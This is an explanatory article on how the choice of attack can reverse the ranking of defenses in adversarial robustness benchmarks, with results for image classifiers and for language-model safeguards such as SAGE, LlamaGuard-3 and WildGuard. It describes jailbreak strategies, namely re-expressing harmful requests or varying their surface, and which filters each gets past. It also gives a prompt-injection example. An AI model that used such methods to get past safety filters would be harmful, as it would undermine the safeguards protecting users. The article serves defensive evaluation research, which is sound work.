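# How the choice of attack can reverse the ranking of defenses in adversarial robustness benchmarks

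## Defenses, attacks and what a ranking between defenses measures

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep working correctly when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Researchers showed in 2004 that they could get messages past the simple classifiers in spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) recount in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Thousands of papers have followed, many of which propose a defense. Researchers compare these defenses with benchmarks, in which they run a set of attacks against each defense, count how often the attacks succeed, and rank the defenses by the results. The ranking depends on the attacks used, so a different set can put the top defense behind one that it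 had beaten.

### Attacks on classifiers and on language models

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A few black and white stickers on a stop sign may cause the classifier to read it as a speed limit sign, though any driver still sees a stop sign. The stickered sign is an adversarial example, an input that someone has modified, often only slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. In most experiments, the modification is a change to the pixel values that is too small for a person to notice.

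Attacks on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use text. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and rewords a request that the model was trained to refuse, such as one for instructions for building a weapon, until the model complies. In a prompt injection, the user is often the victim. For example, a stranger might email someone whose AI assistant can read and send mail, and include an instruction to forward private correspondence, which the assistant then follows. Vassilev and colleagues attribute this weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel.

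A claim that a system is robust means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, can see and may do. For image classifiers, the threat model can be exact. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defenses, defines it as a set of permitted changes to the picture. One of its leaderboards for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, lets the attacker shift every pixel value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. That limit is the attacker's budget. For language models, the budget is more often a number of attempts, since nobody has an agreed measure of how far a reworded request is from the original.

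The threat model also fixes the attacker's access. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) uses three levels. An attacker with the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can inspect the whole model and compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. An attacker with scores can only send inputs, but sees the probability the model assigns to each possible output. The most restricted attacker sees only the final label or text, as an ordinary customer would. Each level includes the access that more restricted levels have, so an attacker with the weights can do at least as well as one without them.

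### Families of attack and of defense

An attacker's access largely determines which attacks they can use. Gradient attacks need the model's weights, or a similar model with public weights, because attacks that work on one model often work on another. Score-based attacks estimate the gradient from changes in the model's scores, and decision-based attacks use only the final label. Against language models, Nasr and colleagues used gradient attacks, reinforcement learning (a second model learns from feedback to write better attacks), search (a program alters candidate texts and keeps the promising ones) and human red-teamers (people who probe a system for weaknesses by hand). More than 500 people took part in their online competition.

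Attacks also differ in what they vary. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeated-attempt attack as a way of re-expressing the request, combined with a search that retries until a version gets past the defense. One attack may vary the spelling and capitalization, while another puts the whole request into a different form. Even with the same number of attempts, the two can test a defense in quite different ways.

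Defenses also fall into families, according to where they intervene. Two families change the model itself. In adversarial training, developers train the model to respond correctly to adversarial examples that they generate during training. This usually lowers the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs somewhat. Other training methods change the model's internal representations, the patterns of numbers it computes between input and output, so that patterns that led to harmful text no longer do so. Circuit Breakers is the best-known example.

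Another group of defenses changes the input before the model sees it. Input transformation rewrites or cleans the request, for instance by paraphrasing it, in the hope of disrupting the attack. Randomization makes several copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on them and combines the results. An attack that depends on exact details of the input tends to fail on most copies.

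A screening filter is a separate classifier that blocks or passes a request before the model answers. A self-check defense has the protected model judge the request or its own answer. Some defenses belong to more than one family. SAGE, a published defense that Zhang and colleagues tested, is both an input transformation and a self-check, because it rewrites each request into a task in which the model assesses the request before responding.

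### What the numbers count

The basic measure for all these defenses is the attack success rate, the share of test cases on which an attack achieves its goal. A lower rate is better for the defense. With language models, a person, a classifier or another model has to judge whether the attack achieved its goal. When the attacker has many attempts, researchers often report coverage instead, which is the share of test cases that the attacker breaks at least once within a stated number of tries.

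Papers on images more often report robust accuracy, where higher is better. Croce and colleagues define it strictly as the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted change. The leading CIFAR-10 entry in their paper had 92.23% accuracy on unaltered images and 66.58% under attack, so the attacks made the classifier mislabel about 28% of the images it had labeled correctly.

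All such results fit in one table, the results grid, with a row for each attack, a column for each defense and a success rate in each cell. No published grid is complete. Some rows are static attacks, which are fixed sets of inputs prepared without reference to the defense under test and which anyone can reuse. Other rows are adaptive attacks, which someone designs or optimizes against the particular defense. An adaptive attacker does not need the model's weights if they know or can guess how the defense works and can adjust to its responses.

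Static attacks take little effort to run and make defenses easy to compare, since every defense faces the same inputs. Adaptive attacks make comparison harder because each defense faces a different attack, and at best the attacks are matched in effort. Nasr and colleagues chose for each of 12 defenses the attack they thought most likely to work, and mostly kept the defense's original test procedure. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, but they warn that their figures do not necessarily allow comparison between defenses. The warning is right, since the figures refute claims of robustness and were not meant to rank the defenses.

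### The best attack and the attacks that someone ran

A defense is as secure as its worst result against any attack that the threat model allows. A benchmark gives its worst result against the attacks that somebody ran. Write S(a, d) for the success rate of attack a against defense d, T for all the attacks that the threat model allows, and R for the ones in the benchmark. (A strategy of trying several attacks in turn counts as an attack too.) Then

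$$S_{\text{worst}}(d)=\max_{a\in T}S(a,d),\qquad S_{\text{measured}}(d)=\max_{a\in R}S(a,d).$$

Since R is part of T, the measured rate cannot exceed the worst-case rate. The difference between the two is the attack gap, G(d). For images, Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy is in general intractable, and for the usual sets of permitted changes the problem is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer. Every attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, but a poor attack gives a loose one, which, as *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) puts it, "may give a false sense of security". Certified methods give a lower bound, often far below the true value, by proving that no permitted change can fool the classifier on a given image.

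*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) argued that the usual attacks are a tractable stand-in for the worst case, and that developers may improve a defense's results against them without improving its worst-case robustness. A defense can lower the measured attack success rate by withstanding attacks in general or only by making the usual ones fail, and the rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

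For a ranking, the size of the gap matters less than whether it is the same for both defenses. A line of arithmetic shows why:

$$S_{\text{worst}}(A)-S_{\text{worst}}(B)=\big[S_{\text{measured}}(A)-S_{\text{measured}}(B)\big]+\big[G(A)-G(B)\big].$$

If a benchmark overestimates the accuracy under attack of defenses A and B by 20 points each, it still ranks them correctly. If it overestimates A's accuracy by 40 points and measures B's correctly, it can place A 20 points above B when A is actually 20 points below.

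RobustBench tries to reduce the risk that a different attack would reverse its ranking. Its standard test, AutoAttack, is an ensemble of four attacks, and the leaderboard excludes classifiers that use randomness, have zero gradients or run an optimization loop for each input. Croce and colleagues explain that standard attacks tend to fail against such designs whether or not the designs are secure. They concede that these exclusions may bias the leaderboard, and whole families of defense are left unranked. The order of the remaining defenses is more believable but still uncertain. The top two CIFAR-10 entries in the paper had robust accuracies of 66.58% and 65.88%, so a new attack that lowered the leader's accuracy by one point more than the runner-up's would swap them.

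Testing more attacks helps, but no finite number of attacks turns the measured rate into the worst case. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) uses the term "attack frontier" for the worst-case estimate that a given pool of attacks produces against a model. The term is useful because it is a reminder that any ranking of defenses is relative to the pool of attacks used.

### Two ways for an order to flip

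Take an invented grid with two attacks and two defenses. The cells hold attack success rates, so low numbers favor the defense.

| | Defense A | Defense B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 10% | 30% |
| Attack 2 | 50% | 20% |

Along the rows, Defense A is better under attack 1, but Defense B is better under attack 2. This is a ranking reversal, in which changing the attack reverses the order of two defenses. Down the columns, attack 2 is much stronger than attack 1 against Defense A, but weaker against Defense B. This is an attack inversion, in which changing the defense reverses which of two attacks is stronger. Zhang and colleagues measured such an inversion between a self-check defense and a screening filter.

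Reversals and inversions often occur together, but a reversal can occur without an inversion. If the bottom row were 60% and 40%, A would still win under attack 1 and lose under attack 2, but attack 2 would be the stronger attack against both defenses. A tester who knew this could run only attack 2 without understating the danger to either defense. With an inversion, neither attack is stronger against both defenses, so a tester who runs only one will understate the danger to one of them.

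In the grid, the highest attack success rate is 50% against A and 30% against B, so B is the safer choice against an attacker who has both attacks. A benchmark that used only attack 1 would have ranked A first. The full grid's ranking could also change, because a third attack that succeeded 70% of the time against B and 40% against A would put A first again.

People who have to protect a product often choose a defense by its rank. They have two or three candidates and will probably install only one, because each has drawbacks. A filter adds delay and computation and rejects some harmless requests, and adversarial training makes the model a little worse at its ordinary work. A benchmark that overstates the security of every candidate equally would leave them overconfident but with the right defense, whereas one with the wrong order leads them to install the weaker one. Attackers see the product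 after the choice and have no reason to use only the benchmark's attacks. If the buyer trusted the ranking under attack 1 and installed Defense A, an attacker who switches to attack 2 succeeds half the time. Against Defense B, the better of the two attacks would have succeeded 30% of the time.

Some ranking reversals reflect a real difference between threat models rather than a mistake. Suppose attack 2 needs the model's weights, but the product gives users only answers. Attack 2 is then outside the buyer's threat model, and Defense A is the better choice until the weights leak or someone finds a version of attack 2 that needs only the answers.

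## How two attacks can put the same two defenses in opposite order

Take two attacks, $a$ and $b$, and two defenses, 1 and 2, and let $S(a,1)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ against Defense 1. The gap between the defenses is $S(a,1)-S(a,2)$ under attack $a$ and $S(b,1)-S(b,2)$ under attack $b$. In a ranking reversal these two gaps have opposite signs. They therefore cannot be equal, and the difference between them, which statisticians call the interaction, cannot be zero:

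$$I=\big[S(a,1)-S(a,2)\big]-\big[S(b,1)-S(b,2)\big]=S(a,1)-S(a,2)-S(b,1)+S(b,2).$$

The same four terms can be grouped by defense instead:

$$I=\big[S(a,1)-S(b,1)\big]-\big[S(a,2)-S(b,2)\big].$$

The first bracket is now the gap between the two attacks against Defense 1, and the second is the gap against Defense 2. An attack inversion gives these brackets opposite signs, so it also requires a non-zero interaction. When the interaction is zero, switching attacks changes both defenses' scores by the same number of points, so neither the defenses nor the attacks change order.

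A non-zero interaction is necessary but not sufficient. Let $D$ be the average of the two gaps between the defenses, and $E$ the average of the two gaps between the attacks. The gaps between the defenses are then $D+I/2$ and $D-I/2$, and the gaps between the attacks are $E+I/2$ and $E-I/2$. It follows that

$$\text{ranking reversal}\iff |I|>2|D|,\qquad \text{attack inversion}\iff |I|>2|E|.$$

The same interaction appears in both conditions but must exceed a different threshold in each, so a reversal in the order of the attacks does not imply a reversal in the order of the defenses, or vice versa. Suppose attack $a$ succeeds 10% of the time against Defense 1 and 60% against Defense 2, while attack $b$ succeeds 30% and 40% of the time. Defense 1 is better under both attacks, but $b$ is stronger against Defense 1 and $a$ is stronger against Defense 2. Here $I$ is −40 points, $D$ is −30 and $E$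 is zero, so the attacks change order and the defenses do not. If the attacks and defenses in this example exchange roles, the defenses change order and the attacks do not.

When two defenses are about equally good on average, $D$ is small, and a modest interaction is enough to reverse their order. Defenses that work in different ways tend to produce large interactions, which can reverse the order even when $D$ is large.

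### A self-check defense and a filter on one model

Zhang and colleagues measured a large interaction on Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta with public weights. They gave each attack 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests, or "behaviors", from the public collection HarmBench, so every cell of their grid is based on 10,000 replies. A behavior counted as broken if another language model judged at least one attempt successful.

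The two defenses were SAGE, the self-check defense, and LlamaGuard-3, a screening filter. The two attacks had the same goals and the same number of attempts. In the many-variants attack, each attempt changed the surface of the request, so the defense received 100 different texts. In the fixed-form attack, the attacker rewrote the request once in a quite different form and sent that text 100 times, so the attempts differed only because of randomness in the system's replies.

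With no defense in place, the two attacks had similar results on this model, with the many-variants attack breaking 89 behaviors and the fixed-form attack breaking 95. The many-variants attack broke fewer behaviors against SAGE (3) than against LlamaGuard-3 (16), while the fixed-form attack broke more against SAGE (67) than against LlamaGuard-3 (13).

SAGE is better than the filter by 13 behaviors under one attack and worse by 54 under the other, so the interaction is −67. Its magnitude is well above that of $2D$ (41), the threshold for a reversal, and slightly above that of $2E$ (−61), the threshold for an inversion.

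The inversion depends on a difference of only three behaviors, since LlamaGuard-3 failed on 16 under the many-variants attack and 13 under the fixed form. It failed on ten behaviors only under the many variants and on seven only under the fixed form. A paired test gives a p-value of 0.63, so Zhang and colleagues treat the difference as unresolved.

The evidence that the defenses change order is much stronger. The smaller of the two gaps between them is 3 behaviors against 16. Even under the least favorable assumption, that no behavior was broken under both defenses, two equally good defenses would produce a split that uneven in fewer than one experiment in 200. The results for Llama with these two defenses therefore establish that the order of the defenses changes, but not that the order of the attacks does.

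### Distinct attempts wear down the filter, and form defeats the self-check

Zhang and colleagues propose an explanation based on how a filter treats repeated text. The filter's verdict depends only on the text, so 100 copies of one text all get the same verdict, while 100 different texts get up to 100 separate chances to pass. This pattern appears in LlamaGuard-3's records for the fixed form, where 86 behaviors never got through, 10 got through every time, and only 4 got through some of the time. The surface variants passed less often per attempt, at 2.6% against 13.2% for the fixed form, but they got at least one text through on 53 behaviors, compared with 14 for the fixed form.

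SAGE wraps the request in instructions to assess it, and the model assesses and answers in a single reply, so there is no separate filter for an attacker to search for holes. If the model still recognizes a request after a change of spelling, changing the spelling again gains the attacker little, but any form the model handles badly is a weakness on every attempt.

Zhang and colleagues could not test this explanation with the two attacks alone, because the attacks differ in two ways. One changes the form of the request, and the other varies the text between attempts. The researchers therefore ran the missing combinations to complete a factorial design. They also added an attack that reworded the request differently for each attempt without changing its meaning.

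| What the attempts contain | No defense | SAGE | LlamaGuard-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, same text each time | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Plain request, new surface variant each time | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| Plain request, reworded each time | 69 | not run | 52 |
| Re-expressed form, same text each time | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| Re-expressed form, reworded each time | 99 | 74 | 57 |

*Behaviors broken out of 100 on Llama-3.1-8B, from Zhang and colleagues.*

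SAGE's count rose mainly when the request was re-expressed. When every attempt used the same text, re-expressing the request raised the count from 7 to 67, an increase of 60 (95% interval 49 to 70). Rewording the re-expressed request between attempts added another 7 (−2 to 16). For LlamaGuard-3, the increase came mainly from rewording. Rewording the re-expressed request between attempts raised the count from 13 to 57, an increase of 44 (34 to 54). When the text already varied between attempts, re-expressing it added only 5 (−8 to 17).

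The design also shows that the form of the request matters, and that SAGE does not fail simply because the attacker keeps asking. Repeating the plain request 100 times broke 7 behaviors under SAGE. If persistence alone explained the result, the number should have been close to 67.

Variation may still affect SAGE, because the interval for its effect includes zero, which Zhang and colleagues note leaves the effect unresolved. They also never ran the reworded plain request against SAGE, so the SAGE column shows the effect of form only where the text stays the same. All of these results come from one model. The finding that form matters for the self-check and variation matters for the filter is therefore well supported on Llama-3.1-8B but is a hypothesis for other models.

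The table also shows that a small set of attacks can make a defense look stronger than it is. SAGE beats the filter in only one of the four rows with results for both defenses, the many-variants attack. With the two original attacks, the worst result was 67 for SAGE and 16 for the filter, which makes the filter look very strong. Adding the reworded attacks raises the worst results to 74 for SAGE and 57 for the filter, which cuts the filter's lead from 51 behaviors to 17.

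### Getting past a filter is only half of a successful attack

An attacker who faces a filter has to do two things. At least one attempt must pass the filter, and the protected model must then comply. Zhang and colleagues write the attacker's coverage as a product of the two:

$$\text{coverage}=\text{share of behaviors admitted}\times\text{share of admitted behaviors that convert}.$$

On Llama with LlamaGuard-3, the many-variants attack got 53 behaviors past the filter and converted 30% of them, for 16 successes. The fixed form got only 14 past the filter but converted 93% of them, for 13 successes.

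To see which factor belongs to the filter, they repeated the test with two more protected models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They also used a second filter, which standardizes the text before passing it to a classifier called WildGuard.

| Filter | Protected model | Admitted, many variants | Admitted, fixed form | Broken, many variants | Broken, fixed form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Llama-3.1-8B | 93 | 60 | 78 | 58 |
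| WildGuard | Qwen2.5-7B | 93 | 60 | 63 | 58 |
| WildGuard | Gemma-2-9B | 93 | 60 | 34 | 59 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | Llama-3.1-8B | 53 | 14 | 16 | 13 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | Qwen2.5-7B | 53 | 16 | 13 | 14 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | Gemma-2-9B | 53 | 14 | 11 | 14 |

*Behaviors out of 100, from Zhang and colleagues. The "broken" counts for Qwen and Gemma follow from the shares they publish.*

The admitted counts barely change between models because the filter runs before the model receives anything. The difference between 14 and 16 comes from randomness in LlamaGuard-3. A tester can therefore measure the admitted count once, without a judge, and reuse it for any model behind the same filter.

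A fixed form that gets past LlamaGuard-3 nearly always gets an answer from any of the three models, but a surface variant that gets past is still an ordinary harmful request with odd spelling, and the model can refuse it. Gemma refuses most often. With no defense, the many-variants attack broke 62 behaviors on Gemma, compared with 89 on Llama and 92 on Qwen. So of the same 93 behaviors that LlamaGuard-3 admitted, the attack broke 78 on Llama and 34 on Gemma.

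The filter also affects conversion somewhat. WildGuard passes 44.7% of the surface variants, so the model receives an admitted behavior about 45 times and has to refuse every time. LlamaGuard-3 passes so few that the model often receives an admitted behavior only once.

Whether the many-variants attack is stronger than the fixed form against a filter therefore depends on the model behind the filter. Zhang and colleagues compare the attacks by retention, which is the number of behaviors an attack breaks against a defense divided by the number it breaks with no defense. The many-variants attack has higher retention in four of the six pairings of filter and model, which reverses the order seen against SAGE. Of the other two pairings, the fixed form leads by 0.61 to 0.55 with Gemma behind WildGuard, and the attacks are nearly level with Qwen behind LlamaGuard-3. Zhang and colleagues conclude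 that their data do not support a general claim that filters reverse the order of attacks in deployed systems.

The many-variants attack is ahead in four of the six pairings by retention, but in only three by the plain counts in the table. The pairing that changes is Gemma behind LlamaGuard-3, where the many variants broke 11 behaviors and the fixed form broke 14. The many variants have the higher retention there only because they broke fewer behaviors to begin with, 62 against 97.

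Dividing by the undefended figure scales a whole row of the results grid by the same number. This can't change the order of the defenses within that row, but it can change which attack looks stronger within a column. Switching from counts to retention therefore preserves a ranking reversal on a given model but may remove an attack inversion.

### The attacks change places more readily than the defenses

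Interpreting these results, Zhang and colleagues write that two defenders who benchmark with different attacks "rank the same two defenses in opposite orders at the boundary", meaning at the filter's own verdict. They add that the order also reverses end to end more often than not.

Their boundary figures show no reversal, because LlamaGuard-3 is the stricter filter under both attacks. On Llama, it admits 14 behaviors under the fixed form and 53 under the many variants, while WildGuard admits 60 and 93. SAGE can't show a reversal either, since it has no filter and therefore no boundary figure. The order of the attacks does change across their defenses. The fixed form does much better than the many variants against SAGE, but gets fewer behaviors past either filter.

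The end-to-end half of the claim is also doubtful. On Qwen, the fixed form keeps 23% of its reach against SAGE and 60% against the WildGuard filter, while the many-variants attack keeps none against SAGE and 68% against WildGuard. The order of the attacks reverses between the two defenses, but SAGE is the better defense against both, so a defender would choose it whichever attack they had used. This compares results from separate rounds of data collection, which Zhang and colleagues advise against because a cell can shift by a few behaviors between rounds. Such shifts are unlikely to change the ranking, since the smaller of SAGE's two leads is 37 percentage points.

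The other pairings of SAGE with a filter call for the same caution. SAGE wins under the many-variants attack in all six pairings, so the order reverses only if the filter wins under the fixed form. LlamaGuard-3 wins decisively on Llama, but WildGuard loses on Gemma, with 59 behaviors broken against SAGE's 15. In the remaining three pairings, the filter leads narrowly, by 9 behaviors with WildGuard on Llama, 8 with LlamaGuard-3 on Qwen and 1 with LlamaGuard-3 on Gemma. When Zhang and colleagues corrected a flaw in how they built the fixed form, SAGE's count on Llama fell from 67 to 61 in one run and 59 in another. Its count on Gemma fell from 15 to 8 in a second run. Leads of 1 to 9 behaviors between rounds are therefore not good evidence of which defense ranks higher.

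There is, however, a real reversal between the two filters in the same data, and it involves the attack that rewords the request:

| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaGuard-3 admits | WildGuard admits | LlamaGuard-3 broken | WildGuard broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New surface variant each time | 53 | 93 | 16 | 78 |
| Reworded each time | 86 | 67 | 52 | 26 |

LlamaGuard-3 is much better than WildGuard at filtering attacks that make surface changes, but WildGuard is better against attacks that change the wording. The ranking reverses both at the boundary and in the final count. Both attacks typically sent 100 different texts per behavior, so the number of distinct texts can't explain the reversal.

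Zhang and colleagues predicted that rewording would get more behaviors through both filters than surface changes would, but they report that this prediction failed for WildGuard. They now say that a new text counts as a new chance only if it varies something the particular filter is sensitive to. This theory is weaker than their original one because nobody can tell from the attack alone how many chances it will get. It also implies that two defenses in the same family can switch ranks. These two filters do, so comparing defenses within one family doesn't rule out the kind of reversal seen between SAGE and LlamaGuard-3.

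### Image classifiers trained on one kind of change and attacked with another

Such reversals are older than language-model defenses. A developer who uses adversarial training must choose which adversarial examples to generate, and usually limits the changes to the input by a norm, which measures their size. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of all the changes, ignoring their signs, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. An $\ell_\infty$ limit allows a small change to every pixel. An $\ell_1$ limit also lets the attacker concentrate the entire change in a few pixels.

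Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 models on CIFAR-10 with nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Three types used the norms. Others shifted colors, moved pixels around, altered the picture in its compressed form or limited how different the altered picture could look from the original. Because some attacks are harder to withstand, the researchers divided each model's accuracy under an attack by the accuracy of a small network trained on that attack, and multiplied by 100. As with retention, this doesn't change the order of the models under that attack, because the divisor is the same for every model.

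Two of the 16 models allow a nearly controlled comparison because they share an architecture and a training recipe, which includes extra artificial images, but one trained on $\ell_2$ changes and the other on $\ell_\infty$ changes. On the average over all attacks, the $\ell_2$ version ranked second, with a score of 65.44, and the $\ell_\infty$ version ranked seventh. On elastic attacks, which smoothly distort the image, the $\ell_\infty$ version ranked first, with a score of 38.48.

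The $\ell_\infty$ version beats the $\ell_2$ version on elastic attacks but loses to it on the average, so it must lose on at least one other type of attack, and those two attacks rank the versions in opposite order. Accuracy on unaltered pictures also counts toward the average, but it is only one of 181 items, too little to explain the difference. Someone worried about elastic distortion would pick the model in seventh place.

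The ranking of the models that Dai and colleagues trained themselves also depended on the attack. They generated training examples using a measure of visual similarity instead of a norm, and compared networks trained with and without a million artificial images. The extra images improved the worst score under attacks based on norms, compression and visual similarity, but lowered it substantially under attacks that shift colors and move individual pixels. Larger networks tended to do better under those last two attacks, and smaller ones under the rest. A researcher who tested only with norms would therefore recommend the extra images and a smaller network, while one who tested only with color shifts would recommend a larger network without the extra images.

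Researchers partly understand why the training norm should matter. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) measures the smallest cap on the change to any one pixel at which an $\ell_1$ attack keeps at least 95% of its effect. For the APGD-L1 attack, that cap was 32/255 against a model trained on $\ell_1$ changes. Against models trained on $\ell_\infty$ changes, the attack kept 95% of its effect only when there was no cap.

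Training on small changes everywhere may leave a model open to large changes in a few places. That would explain this result, but not the result for SLIDE, which is also an $\ell_1$ attack. SLIDE met the standard against the $\ell_\infty$ models with a cap of 64 steps on CIFAR-10 and only 4 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. These results show that the effect of training depends on the attack, but they do not rank any defenses.

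One remedy is to report accuracy under each attack separately. *S2O* (2026), which proposes a training method, gives accuracy under $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, along with the union accuracy, which is the share of images that the model labels correctly under all three. The union accuracy can't exceed the lowest of the three figures. It is the right measure when an attacker can use any of the three norms, and the separate figures let readers see whether two models rank differently under different attacks.

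### Four tactics against defenses that mislead the search

The attacks in the examples so far change the input in visibly different ways, but the ranking of two defenses can also reverse when the attacks differ only in how they search. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) used one score-based attack and changed only its rule for keeping or discarding a candidate image.

A score-based attacker watches the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other. When the margin falls below zero, the classifier has made a mistake. The standard tactic keeps a candidate if it lowers the margin. The defenses in this study try to make the margin a bad guide. RND adds random noise to the picture before the classifier processes it. AAA leaves the picture and the predicted label alone and falsifies the scores. Its first version, AAA-linear, divides the scale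 into intervals of width $\tau$ and replaces the true margin $L$ with

$$L_{\text{shown}}=2\lfloor L/\tau\rfloor\,\tau+\tau-L.$$

Inside each interval, the margin shown to the attacker rises as the true margin falls. An attacker who tries to lower the shown margin therefore moves away from an adversarial example. The weakness of this defense is that the reversal is consistent, so an attacker can make progress by raising the shown margin instead.

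Reviewers pointed this out, and AAA's developers responded with AAA-sine, whose shown margin rises over some stretches and falls over others. Fu, Guo and Luo propose a further variant, DLD, which cuts each interval into many narrow bands. The shown margin moves the right way in one band and the wrong way in the next, with a jump between them.

They tested each defense against four tactics: the standard one, one that reverses direction when the search stalls, one that keeps some worse candidates at a constant rate, and one, called annealing, that keeps worse candidates with a probability that changes during the search. Each cell gives the accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the classifier had labeled correctly before any attack or defense. Higher numbers now mean a better defense, but the algebra is the same.

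| RegNet-Y classifier | No defense | RND | AAA-sine | AAA-linear | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.1 | 49.8 | 61.7 | 79.9 | 76.4 |
| Constant exploration | 32.4 | 56.7 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 69.4 |
| Annealing | 61.5 | 62.5 | 62.6 | 68.5 | 66.3 |
| Reversing | 6.9 | 57.6 | 41.5 | 17.5 | 77.7 |

*Accuracy under attack in percent, from Fu and colleagues, with the weaker of two noise levels for RND and the non-random version of DLD.*

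AAA-linear beats RND by 30 points under the standard tactic and loses to it by 40 under the reversing tactic. This is both a reversal and an inversion, since the standard tactic is stronger against RND. The order of the defenses also flips on the other two classifiers. On one, AAA-linear scores 73.4 and RND 46.4 under the standard tactic, but 22.2 and 55.5 under the reversing tactic. On the other, the scores are 91.9 and 71.3 under the standard tactic, and 40.6 and 77.0 under the reversing tactic.

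AAA-linear and AAA-sine also change places. AAA-linear leads 79.9 to 61.7 under the standard tactic but trails 17.5 to 41.5 under the reversing tactic. The reversing tactic is stronger against both defenses, so this is a reversal without an inversion. AAA-sine was designed to fix a flaw in AAA-linear, but it scores 18 points lower under the standard tactic, so people relying on a leaderboard built on that tactic would have been steered away from the fix.

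In the same grid, which attack is stronger depends on the defense, but the ranking of the defenses stays the same. The standard tactic is stronger than annealing against RND and weaker against DLD, and DLD has the higher accuracy under both.

DLD, the defense that the paper proposes, ranks first only because of its results under the reversing tactic. Under every other tactic, AAA-linear scores higher on all three classifiers. Fu and colleagues ran each experiment once, so a lead of a point or two on 1,000 pictures could be chance, but under constant exploration AAA-linear leads by between 5 and 7 points on each classifier. Their claim that DLD consistently outperforms earlier defenses is true of the worst result in each column, which on RegNet-Y is 66.3 for DLD and 17.5 for AAA-linear, but not of the results for each tactic.

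On the WideResNet-50 classifier, the undefended model's accuracy was 1.6% under the standard tactic but 58.1% under annealing. Annealing is a poor attack on an undefended model because it keeps worse candidates even though the scores are perfectly reliable. Accuracy under annealing was 56.7% with RND and 55.9% with AAA-sine, so a benchmark that used only annealing would suggest that both defenses do slight harm and would miss almost all of their effect.

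Fu and colleagues repeated the grid with an $\ell_2$ limit on the size of the change, and the main reversals reappeared on all three classifiers, so they are not specific to one norm. On RegNet-Y, AAA-linear scored 90.1 and RND 54.6 under the standard tactic, but under the reversing tactic AAA-linear scored 27.3 and RND 64.2. The reversal comes from the match between the search rule and the way AAA falsifies the scores. The reversing tactic does not reduce DLD's accuracy on RegNet-Y.

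## Why weak or untailored attacks flatter some defenses more than others

On the RegNet-Y classifier, testing with only the standard search tactic instead of the most effective of the four would have overestimated AAA-linear's robustness by 62 points and DLD's by 10, and would have ranked the two defenses in the wrong order. Weak or untailored attacks often produce errors this uneven, for reasons that depend on how each defense works.

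### When the difference in gaps exceeds the real difference

The measured success rate is the worst-case rate minus the attack gap. If A is the weaker defense, a benchmark therefore wrongly puts A first whenever

$$G(A)-G(B)>S_{\text{worst}}(A)-S_{\text{worst}}(B).$$

The order reverses when the difference between the gaps is larger than the real difference between the defenses. Here is an invented example:

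| | Defense A | Defense B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case success rate | 60% | 40% |
| Attack gap | 50 points | 10 points |
| Measured success rate | 10% | 30% |

Defense A is 20 points less robust than defense B. But the benchmark overstates A's robustness by 50 points and B's by only 10, a difference of 40, so A appears 20 points more robust.

A weak attack can still rank defenses correctly if it finds the same share of the possible successes against each one and the test has enough cases to tell small rates apart. That share is the measured rate divided by the worst-case rate. In the example, the attack found a sixth of the possible successes against A and three quarters against B. If it had found a sixth against both, the measured rates would have been 10% and 6.7%, and B would have correctly ranked first.

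The gap also can't exceed the worst-case rate. A bad test can hide at most 40 points of weakness in B but up to 60 in A, so it can overstate the weaker defense's robustness by more.

Calculating the exact gap between an attack's success rate and the worst case requires knowing the worst case, but a stronger attack gives a minimum. If one attack succeeds 10% of the time and a later one succeeds 50% of the time on the same cases, the gap in the earlier test was at least 40 percentage points.

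### How a defense can spoil the gradient and stay vulnerable

The standard gradient attack on image classifiers is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a picture $x$ with correct label $y$ and repeats one step:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+\alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_x\,\ell(x_t,y)\big).$$

The loss $\ell$ is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient $\nabla_x\,\ell$ shows which way to change each pixel to raise the loss, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ brings the picture back within the attacker's budget. The attack works only if the computer can calculate a nonzero gradient that points roughly toward pictures the classifier gets wrong.

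A defense can remove that signal without moving a single adversarial example. Take a classifier with two classes, and let $z$ be the lead of the correct class's score over the other. Now multiply both scores by a constant $c$. The usual loss and the size of its slope become

$$\ell=\log(1+e^{-cz}),\qquad \left|\frac{d\ell}{dz}\right|=\frac{c}{1+e^{cz}}.$$

For a picture with a lead of 5, the slope is about 0.007 when $c$ is 1. When $c$ is 100, it is about $100\,e^{-500}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD then takes the sign of zero, which is zero, and leaves the picture unchanged.

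Multiplying both scores by 100 doesn't change which one is larger, so the classifier gives every possible picture the same label as before, and the worst-case attack success rate stays the same. The measured rate under PGD falls, but the entire improvement is attack gap. An attacker who divides the scores by 100 gets the old results back.

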